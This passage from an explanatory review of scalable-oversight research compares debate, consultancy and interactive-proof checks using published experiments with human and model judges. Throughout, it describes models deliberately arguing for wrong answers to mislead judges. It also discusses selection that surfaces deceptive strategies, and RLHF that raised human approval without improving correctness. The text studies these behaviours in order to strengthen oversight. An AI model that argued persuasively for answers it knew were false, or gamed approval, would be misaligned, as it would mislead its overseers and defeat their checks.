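| Judge | Believes right consultants (a) | Believes wrong consultants (b) | Assigned accuracy | Open accuracy |
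|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts everyone | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Trusts nearly everyone | 90% | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Doubts both, but wrong consultants more | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Rarely doubts a right consultant | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 86% |

The third judge can clearly tell good advice from bad, but under open consultancy scores 10 points lower than a judge who always trusts the consultant. The third judge rejects 14 of the consultant's 20 wrong answers, but also 24 of the 80 right ones. To do better than always trusting the consultant here, a judge must reject wrong answers at more than four times the rate of right ones.

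Suppose judges score 76% after debates on the same questions. That is 26 points above a trusting judge's score under assigned consultancy and 4 points below the same judge's score under open consultancy. The first comparison is relevant when a model may be misleading its overseer, and the second when someone is deciding whether to hold a debate or just accept the model's answer.

The second row resembles the experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to Julian Michael in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. With such a judge, much of debate's lead over assigned consultancy may come from the judge believing the consultant too readily. Arnesen and colleagues later trained a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy.

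### Training a model that chooses its side

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) introduced the term for a procedure in which developers train a model to choose a side and justify it, rewarding it according to how convincing a non-expert finds the justification. They then take the side the model picks as the final answer. If the truth is easier to argue for, even a model whose goal is to mislead people earns the most reward by choosing the truth.

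Suppose a judge believes the best case for the truth 60% of the time and the best case for the falsehood 50% of the time. Under assigned consultancy, the judge is right 55% of the time. In open consultancy, a fully trained consultant that knows these figures always argues for the side the judge is more likely to believe, however small the difference. Here that side is the truth, so the consultant's accuracy is 100%. If the figures are reversed, the judge's accuracy under assigned consultancy is 45% and the open consultant's accuracy is 0%.

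Roger argues that open consultancy can even beat debate, for example when only a long calculation reveals the answer. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to begin a calculation that may support the opponent, while a consultant that is free to choose its side can do the calculation first and then argue for the result.

A researcher who had used the 50/50 design replied in the comments that the proper comparison was with "open" debate, in which the model also chooses its side. The researcher also worried that judges would stop paying attention once a model was usually right. Developers might then focus supervision on the model's errors, which would bring the split back towards 50/50.

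Another commenter doubted that the truth is more convincing when only one side speaks. A non-expert might accept an argument that √3 is rational and later accept one that it is irrational. A debate would make the judge choose between them. This objection is serious when the judge knows little about the question, because Roger's argument fails whenever the false side is at least as convincing as the true side.

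Most experiments with open consultancy don't train the consultant to be convincing. In the discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), one participant asked whether a consultant trained this way would learn to argue for answers it thinks are wrong. Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment comes close to testing this. Their model chose its own answers and learned from human approval, which rose while correctness barely changed. The result does not support the hope that such training leads to the truth, but it also does not show whether the model knew which of its answers were wrong.

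### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to both assigned and open consultancy as baselines. To show the problem with open consultancy, they imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would outscore protocols that rely on a weak judge's verdict, even though it involves no oversight. They consider a win for debate over assigned consultancy a useful but weak result, because it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

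Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD). Researchers run a protocol twice on each question, with the model arguing for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other. Then

ASD = log p_true − log p_false

where p_true is the probability the judge gives the right answer after the model argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the wrong answer after the model argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, ASD is about 0.29. A positive value means that a model seeking the judge's belief does better by telling the truth. OpenTrust scores zero, because the judge believes the model completely in both runs. The measure needs no assumption about how often a model would choose to lie.

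Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues demonstrated it on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with wrong answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini judged arguments from stronger models, some of which had a calculator. They tested debate, consultancy, direct judging and Propaganda, a simplified stand-in for RLHF in which the judge reads one argument and cannot reply. They replaced the logarithms with a score based on squared errors to avoid infinite values.

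| Protocol | Average ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Direct judging | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

As printed in the paper, the squared-error formula simplifies to 2(p_true − p_false), so the highest possible score is 2. A debate score of 1.4 means the judge gives the right answer a probability of 85% on average, compared with 81% under direct judging. The simplified formula also ranks protocols in the same order as the judge's average confidence in the right answer when the model argues for each side half the time. The measure therefore supports the 50/50 design more than the critique suggests, and conflicts mainly with open consultancy.

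Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude from consultancy's low score that talking with the consultant makes a judge easier to manipulate. But consultancy and propaganda, the two single-adviser protocols, also used different instructions. The prompt told consultants that it did not matter whether their answer was correct and that their only goal was to convince. Propaganda models received the debaters' prompt, which told them that an opponent would argue the other side. Either the instructions or the conversation could explain the gap between the two protocols. Khan and colleagues found that interaction made little difference, which is a reason to suspect the instructions.

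The problems were also easy enough that the judge did about as well alone as with one argument. The researchers call the experiment small and demonstrative, and note that it relies on models imitating dishonesty when prompted.

### When people already trust the adviser

Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI systems than assigned consultancy is. Users know that the model is usually right and must notice when it is not. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simple remedies help. The questions covered law, medicine and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The model was right on 75% of the questions, so always deferring to it would score 75%.

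In the first study, 192 people answered four questions, chatted freely with the model and then answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Overall accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, which was below the score for deferring to the model. People who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the difference in improvement was not significant. Those who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Telling some participants about a possible bonus had no significant effect.

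The second study gave 106 freelancers much more time. Over several weeks, they read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions would help a non-expert.

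After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. A participant who finds that one of the model's claims is true may trust its conclusion more, even though the error is elsewhere. Paying a later group $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study.

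Recchia and colleagues also re-examined Bowman and colleagues' trial, in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the exam questions, participants who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. Many may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not.

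In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. They also point out that a person judging a debate may already know or guess which answer the model prefers, so the bias can arise without a consultant's speech.

### How random questions expose a lie

The participants in the first study could ask the model anything, but on average they did worse than they would have by always deferring to it. In theory, however, questioning a single expert can help a judge a great deal. A judge who only checks a proof is limited to problems in NP, but one who can ask an expert random questions can verify answers to any problem in PSPACE, by Shamir's theorem (IP = PSPACE).

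A small sum shows how the main method works. Let f(x, y) = xy + x + y. When x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four values of f are 0, 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 5. The expert falsely claims that the sum is 6.

1. The judge asks for the sum over both values of y, written as a formula in x. The true formula is 3x + 1. The expert needs one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, so it offers 4x + 1.
2. The judge picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x, say 7. The expert's formula gives 29, so it must now claim that f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 29. The true sum is 22.
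3. The judge asks for f(7, y) as a formula in y. The true formula is 8y + 7, but the expert needs values that add up to 29, so it offers 15y + 7.
4. The judge picks a random y, say 4. The expert's formula gives 67, but the judge calculates that f(7, 4) = 39 and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the false formula has at most a 1 in 101 chance of matching the true one in each round. With fifty variables, the judge would need about fifty rounds instead of adding more than a quadrillion values.

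The method works because f has a value at x = 7, even though the question concerned only 0 and 1. A person's "yes" or "no" about whether a study is flawed doesn't extend to other values in this way. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge needs only one human judgment if people's answers follow a suitable formula of this kind, but there is little reason to expect opinions about contracts or studies to do so.

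Ordinary conversation lacks other parts of the method too. A judge usually asks about whatever seems doubtful, which the consultant's words can influence. Nobody knows how likely such a question is to expose a false claim, so a good reply is weak evidence that the claim is true. The consultant can also adapt each reply to the questions asked so far. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, by contrast, the expert must first send a checksum, a short code calculated from all the answers it relies on, which makes those answers hard to change later.

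*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) instead proposes saving the model's state and restoring it before every question, which works much like the copies in OpenAI's cross-examination. Its experiments are only a proof of concept. In the largest ones, the expert did about 60 times as much work as computing the answer directly would have taken, and the judge could have estimated the answer without the expert using about as many samples.

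In theory, a second expert may not always add anything. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that any debate in which the honest opponent can work efficiently can be replaced by a one-expert protocol with the same guarantees. Intuitively, the judge could run such an opponent as part of the checking procedure.

### Consultancy with random checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, try to add reliable checks to a conversation between a person and one model. In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and an organiser decides whether to accept it:

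1. Before the conversation, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel must not overlap.
2. In each round, the organiser draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.
3. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule. If it passes, the organiser multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by 1/r.
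4. The organiser accepts once the score reaches 1/δ and rejects if the rounds run out first.

Here δ is the largest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and r is the maximum chance that a false claim passes one check. We calculate r as 1 − c(1 − q), where q is the maximum chance of passing if the organiser makes no mistakes, and c is the minimum chance that the organiser carries out the check correctly. If these figures are right, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the model says. The organiser may ask other questions to understand the schedule, but the answers don't raise the score.

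The organiser may need many checks. If a schedule has 100 requirements and only one conflict, q is 99%. With c at 90% and δ at 5%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and would catch the conflict 99% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes were independent. A mistake on any of the 332 checks could also lead the organiser to reject a true schedule.

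The method does better when each check is likely to expose an error. A person can check a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) by multiplying both sides of the claim by a random column of zeros and ones and comparing the results. This exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3% after five such checks, and at most 6.2% after one full multiplication with the same total effort. These figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, its limit would fall to 3.4%.

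The researchers also ran simulations in which one model questioned another without the random checks or the running score. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones without any change. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% to 9% of runs. On 513 harder questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. No people took part, so a person's reliability in carrying out the protocol's checks is still an assumption.

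## Which works better when the judge cannot see the evidence?

The first comparisons of debate with consultancy used the QuALITY stories, which the experts could read but the judge could not. Two earlier experiments, in 2022, found no benefit from debate on these stories, but they let judges look at the story briefly and did not include consultancy.

### Two experiments that found no benefit

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced freelance writers for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. For each question, the researchers collected one argument for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents when a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong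 one, which is harder to defend.

The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the whole story. In one condition they saw only the story, in another they also saw the excerpts, and in a third they saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts helped, but adding the arguments did not. On about half of the questions, where the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked the same way on the other questions.

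Of the 91 workers who completed a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Workers who reported reading the excerpts were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

The two writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in either. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore paid writers to argue against the existing arguments. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment. They answered once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and could abstain. For comparison, they also judged questions with excerpts but no arguments.

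Without arguments, judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time at both stages. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time at the first stage and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The researchers then changed the payments so that abstaining was the better choice for anyone less than 75% sure. With or without arguments, judges abstained about a fifth to a quarter of the time and answered wrongly about 13% to 14% of the time. Excluding abstentions, no difference in accuracy was significant.

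Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result. Team members read four stories and rated the arguments about them more than 7 out of 10 on average, and nearly nine in ten counter-arguments addressed the argument they were meant to rebut. But some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation, and on these the writer defending the wrong answer was at little disadvantage.

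### Competitive debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the entire story from the judge and recruited stronger debaters. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Participants took turns as debaters and judges, and nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then replied in turn. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software highlighted to show that they were genuine. The judge could ask questions after each round and decided when to end the debate. The software released the two speeches of a round together because the dishonest debater often took longer to write, and the delay could have revealed which debater was lying.

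Judges stated how likely they thought each answer was. Their score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. One who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores below −4, so the rule punishes confident mistakes heavily. Judges received an hourly wage whatever their score, but competed for a place on a leaderboard.

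The team ran 413 sessions between February and August 2023, some with human experts and some with GPT-4. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right.

| Experts | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
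| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

With human experts, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and debate took fewer rounds. It also revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. Human debate was the only condition in which judges scored better than −1, the score for answering 50% at the start. After human consultancies, judges were right 74% of the time but still scored below −1, because they lost points for extra rounds and were confident in some of their wrong answers.

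Judges of human debates were still overconfident when they were more than 90% sure. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. Below 90%, they were too cautious.

The ten-point lead over consultancy is also uncertain. If the protocols were equally good, a difference this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 percentage points, but this assumes that the sessions were independent, and many shared a story or a judge. The researchers also developed consultancy only in June, so the two protocols had somewhat different participants. Adjusting for differences between judges left the result just significant (p = 0.049). A few more wrong verdicts in the debates would have made it non-significant.

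### How the judges went wrong

When the experts were human, judges made about 25 mistakes under each protocol, and Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of each mistake. In 52% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from a dishonest consultant. Overall, dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

When a judge asked a consultant for evidence against its own answer, the consultant could reply that the story contained none. To get around this, participants in feedback sessions recommended asking the consultant to extend a particular quotation, or to quote a part of the story that nobody had mentioned yet, perhaps chosen at random. Choosing the passage at random resembles the random questions of an interactive proof, but a false claim about a story doesn't have to conflict with a randomly chosen passage.

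In 46% of the debate mistakes, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Michael and colleagues think better debaters and a compulsory extra round would prevent many of these errors.

However, better debaters would also be better at lying, and a study of mistakes provides little evidence of how much that would matter. To find chances the dishonest debater missed, the researchers would have had to invent a better lie for each debate, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have refuted it. They acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters argued badly.

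GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much text per round as the human experts did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was even worse at lying. Judges chose the right answer in 87% of the consultancies where GPT-4 defended the wrong one, but in only 74% of those where it defended the right one. A judge can recognize a clumsy lie, but is left in doubt when an honest consultant finds no decisive quotation.

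GPT-4's weakness could therefore explain why consultancy did as well as debate. Michael and colleagues point out that replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Supporters of debate hope for this pattern, but neither change was statistically significant.

### Possible reasons for the change since 2022

Michael and colleagues name three differences that might explain why debate helped in their experiment but not in the earlier ones. The first is that their judges could not see the story, so everything they learned about it came from the experts. The judges in 2022 could search the story themselves, so they needed the arguments less and could ignore them.

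The debates could also continue for as long as the judge wanted. The writers in 2022 faced at most one reply, which they never had to answer, so a false claim was less risky. Lastly, the judges could ask questions. This probably mattered least, because Khan and colleagues later found that human judges of debates were equally accurate with and without questions.

No experiment has changed these features one at a time. The debaters also differed, and their feedback sessions let them learn from lost debates.

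The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help judges who already have excerpts chosen by both sides, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed experts help more than one. Excerpts chosen by both sides may provide much of the benefit of a debate, which would reconcile the results. Michael and colleagues did not test excerpts without arguments, but Khan and colleagues did, and their results support this explanation.

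### Making the models more persuasive

Khan and colleagues ran their human trials between November 2023 and January 2024, using models as the experts. Debates lasted three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time in each round. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round, and a consultant could write up to 300.

The researchers did not train the experts. They made them more persuasive mainly with best-of-N sampling, which selects the best of several attempts:

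1. The expert writes N versions of its next speech, for example 16.
2. A second model, which has not seen the story, reads each version. In debates, it reads it next to a stock reply from the opponent: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
3. The second model estimates how likely it would be to choose the expert's answer, and the version with the highest estimate goes into the transcript.

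Having the expert improve a speech using a model's criticism helped less than choosing among more versions. Neither method requires knowing the right answer, so developers could use both on questions that nobody can answer.

To measure persuasiveness, the team held a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection. It gave them Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

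1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Claude 2.1 without selection had a rating of 0 by definition. GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 versions had a rating of 141, so it should beat Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time. Every debater argued both sides of each question, so none had an advantage from getting the easier answers.

The researchers then rated each debater separately for arguing right answers and wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers also had copies of the same debater argue against each other on new questions. GPT-4-Turbo judged these debates more accurately when the debaters had higher ratings, as did Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

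The table shows the main results, with GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 versions as the expert.

| Judge | Direct judging | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge that knew nothing about the story and one that had all of it. Debate also beat consultancy with every model judge on a larger set of 400 questions.

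The human figures for consultancy and debate come from 953 judgments by 21 people, and the figure for direct judging from a separate trial with 480 judgments. Debate's lead was significant whether judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or could ask questions (p = 0.048). Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy than in the 2023 experiment. Discarding verdicts on finished debates that were less than 75% confident left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Combining several judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%, but the test had only 47 questions, so 98% means one mistake.

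Human judges made mistakes for much the same reasons as in 2023. In 74% of the consultancy mistakes, the judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the debate mistakes, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly.

Debate beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first human trial, which used a version of GPT-4 with the same 32,000-token context window as the 2023 debaters and did not select speeches for persuasiveness. Unless one of the two results was due to chance, other differences, such as the prompts, the fixed number of rounds or the judges, must explain at least part of the improvement over 2023.

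These results come from GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, which were among the leading models of 2023. Much more capable models have since replaced them. A current model would probably miss fewer of the quotations that the honest debater needed, but it might also be better at keeping damaging quotations from the judge.

### Why stronger consultants made judges less accurate

In consultancy, by contrast, more selection lowered the model judge's accuracy. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to judges agreeing more often with stronger consultants.

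With a and b again standing for the chances that the judge believes a right and a wrong consultant,

consultant's win rate = ½(a + b)

judge's accuracy = ½ + ½(a − b)

A consultant can win at most 100% of the rounds in which it argues for the correct answer, so one with a high overall win rate must also win many rounds in which it argues for a wrong answer. If it wins every round, the judge's accuracy is exactly 50%. Julian Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives a win rate of roughly 90% with the model judge, which limits the judge's accuracy to about 60%. The judge's actual accuracy of 54% is therefore close to the highest it could have reached without rejecting the consultant's answer more often.

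Khan and colleagues give two reasons why selection helped dishonest consultants more. Models trained with RLHF already argue well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers have more room to improve. Selection can also pick out deceptive approaches that a model would rarely use otherwise. Suppose a consultant argues for right and wrong answers equally often, and selection raises its win rate from 90% to 95% for right answers and from 70% to 85% for wrong ones. The judge's accuracy then falls from 60% to 55%.

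A debate between two copies of a model has no such limit. One copy must lose, so the average win rate is always 50%, however persuasive the model is. Accuracy rises if selection helps the honest copy more than the dishonest one, as it did with these stories. The rules therefore partly explain why the two trends are opposite. Persuasive skill could still be harmful in debate, because it might help the dishonest copy more on another kind of question.

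Judge accuracy doesn't always fall as consultants improve, either. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the researchers trained the experts' weights. In one test with a single speech, judges became more accurate as the consultants improved, though debate was still the most accurate protocol.

There is less evidence on how persuasiveness affects human judges. In a separate trial, Khan and colleagues had people judge Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, which had ratings of 79 and −60. Both were less persuasive consultants than GPT-4-Turbo, and people judged their debates less accurately than GPT-4-Turbo's. But the two weaker models produced very similar results despite the 139-point gap in their ratings. People and model judges evidently find different things persuasive, so a debater's rating with one kind of judge is only a rough guide to its effect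 on the other.

The choice of judge mattered even among models. Selecting speeches more heavily improved accuracy less when GPT-4-Base picked the speeches and GPT-4-Turbo judged the debate than when GPT-4-Turbo did both.

### The advantage of verified quotations

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by showing the model judge only the arguments or only the quotations. With only the arguments, the judge was less accurate under both protocols, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. With only the quotations, it was much more accurate than with quotations and arguments together, so the arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

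This agrees with the 2022 finding that excerpts helped people and arguments did not. It fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which the honest debater wins by explaining what is wrong with the opponent's case. The researchers kept the arguments because people can follow them more easily and because arguments are closer to how people use language models.

Model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds of debate. In the first round, both debaters write at the same time, so neither can answer the other. Much of the benefit to these judges may therefore have come from seeing evidence for both answers, which double consultancy would also provide. Human judges may benefit more from replies, since Michael and colleagues attributed a quarter of the mistakes in human debates to judges stopping after the first round.

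Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and fewer invented ones. Their persuasiveness ratings therefore partly reflect how much genuine evidence they supplied, which would help a judge whatever the debater's rhetorical skill. In a survey of 16 human judges, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide.

The software cannot detect when a real quotation is taken out of context, but it still helps the honest debater a great deal. Careful readers had all agreed on the answers, so the story usually contains something that supports the right one. The honest debater only has to find it, and the software stops the dishonest debater from inventing a stronger quotation.

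Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and a judge who had never read the original could not tell. They suggest that simulators could supply this evidence in debates about mathematics, and experimental data in debates about physics. But a model may know things from training that it cannot trace to any source. Michael and colleagues give the example of expert intuition formed from many cases, which a few quotations could not convey. Even in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, 26% of the mistakes involved a right answer that was difficult to demonstrate with quotations.

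### When the judge lacks ability instead of information

Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which the judge had all the information. Claude 2 judged debates by GPT-4, a stronger model, on general-knowledge exam questions and did no better than when it answered the questions alone. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, it was less accurate than without debate on nine of ten sets of questions.

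The researchers suspected that the weaker judge was not good enough at weighing arguments. A judge that knows something about the subject can also ignore the debate and rely on its own opinion, but it cannot do this when the answer depends on a story it has never read. Debate may therefore have succeeded on hidden stories because the judge depended on the debaters.

Another problem was that models defending a wrong answer often conceded or admitted the error in their own reasoning. If the dishonest debater always concedes, the judge scores 100% and the experiment provides no evidence about debate. This happened less with the stories, because a long text nearly always contains something that seems to support the most tempting wrong answer. But all the models had been trained with RLHF, which encourages honesty, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with models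 that are inclined to deceive.

Researchers still hide the story from judges. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) does so on the grounds that a judge who sees only the transcript must decide by the quality of the arguments, which makes the result more sensitive to reasoning skill. The test with quotations alone suggests that the result may depend at least as much on who finds the better evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instead pairs a strong model with less capable judges, because a gap in general ability includes skills such as persuasion, which a gap in access to a text does not capture.

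## Does debate help a less able judge who sees all the evidence?

A judge who has never read a story can only guess the answers to questions about it, so almost any genuine quotation helps. A judge who sees all the material can try to work out the answer alone, so a debate is useful only if it improves on that attempt. This test is harder for debate to pass, but it is also more relevant, because people will often have the same code, data or proofs as an advanced AI system and still be unable to tell whether its conclusions are right.

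*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* was an early and very large test of this kind. In it, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that superhuman systems will probably be better than people at mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, so experiments should give the expert more ability than the judge, not just more text. They also doubt that people overseeing such systems would have a tool to verify evidence, like the software that checked quotations in the story experiments.

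### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues converted nine existing question sets to a two-option format and drew 128 questions from each. They kept some tasks in which a text was hidden from the judge, for comparison.

| Type of task | Question sets | What the judge can see |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden article | QuALITY stories; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA (graduate-level science), with an expert's explanation as the article | The question, the options and any passages the experts quote |
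| Text, nothing hidden | MMLU (school and college exams); GSM8K (grade-school mathematics, answered with short programs); PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles); TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions); GPQA without the explanation | Everything |
| Images, nothing hidden | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) | Everything |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, played all the debaters and consultants. It also served as a judge, along with three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, the weakest of the four. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. Both debaters wrote at the same time, and each submitted the most persuasive of its four drafts.

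Debate beat assigned consultancy, in which the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, on both types of text task. How debate compared with direct judging, in which the judge answers alone, depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate against direct judging, hidden article | Debate against direct judging, text with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
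| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and on those questions debate and direct judging also did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). When judges could read the hidden articles, even the weakest judge did better than it did after any debate.

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro could not learn from abler debaters, because the debaters were copies of it. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are therefore the informative judges, and debate helped them only slightly or not at all. The benefit for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence, since it was one of several comparisons and only just significant. The researchers also consider assigned consultancy an easy baseline to beat. They suspect that developers' training methods favour direct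 judging, because models see many plain questions in training and few debates to judge.

Researchers reviewed 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly. Twelve were logic puzzles, and the judge made a logical error in eleven of them. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's case, but the judge did not use this. The other twelve were TruthfulQA questions, half of them ambiguous enough for the dishonest debater to choose a reading that suited its answer. The researchers concluded that better debaters would have fixed only three of the 24 mistakes.

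Changes to the format made little difference. Judges did as well after one round as after three, and as well when debaters submitted their first draft as when they chose from four. Letting the judge reason in writing before its verdict either had no effect or lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's own reasoning may have displaced the better reasoning it had just read. They call the results on rounds and drafts mildly negative signs for debate, because choosing among drafts roughly approximates training and later rounds let the debaters answer each other.

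Stronger debaters also helped less than in the story experiments by Khan and colleagues. In one-round debates between five debaters of different strength, each was more persuasive when it defended the right answer. When an article was hidden from the judges, they became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied less when nothing was hidden, possibly because the judge could rely on its own knowledge.

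### How often judges followed a wrong expert

Most of these comparisons assign the expert an answer to defend. To study what happens when the expert chooses, Kenton and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro every question directly, then selected the consultancies and debates in which it had been assigned the answer it gave. Its answers were correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images.

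Under open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In the debates, a second copy of the model defended the other answer. Judges then rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected some right choices they would have accepted from a lone consultant.

Because the expert is usually right, this exchange can lower overall accuracy. When the judge couldn't see the article, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate. On the other tasks, the two were about equally accurate with the strongest judge, and open consultancy was more accurate with the weaker ones.

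The researchers still consider open debate the better training signal, because a judge who approves an expert's mistakes will reinforce them. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake, since losing some right answers slows training, but rewarding wrong ones could teach a model to be persuasively wrong. However, the experiment reused transcripts in which a model argued for the side it was assigned, so it does not show how an expert would behave if it had knowingly chosen its side.

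### A critic who may agree

All the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and far more capable ones have replaced them. Later experiments used harder problems and no longer required anyone to argue against a correct answer, a change Kenton and colleagues had proposed.

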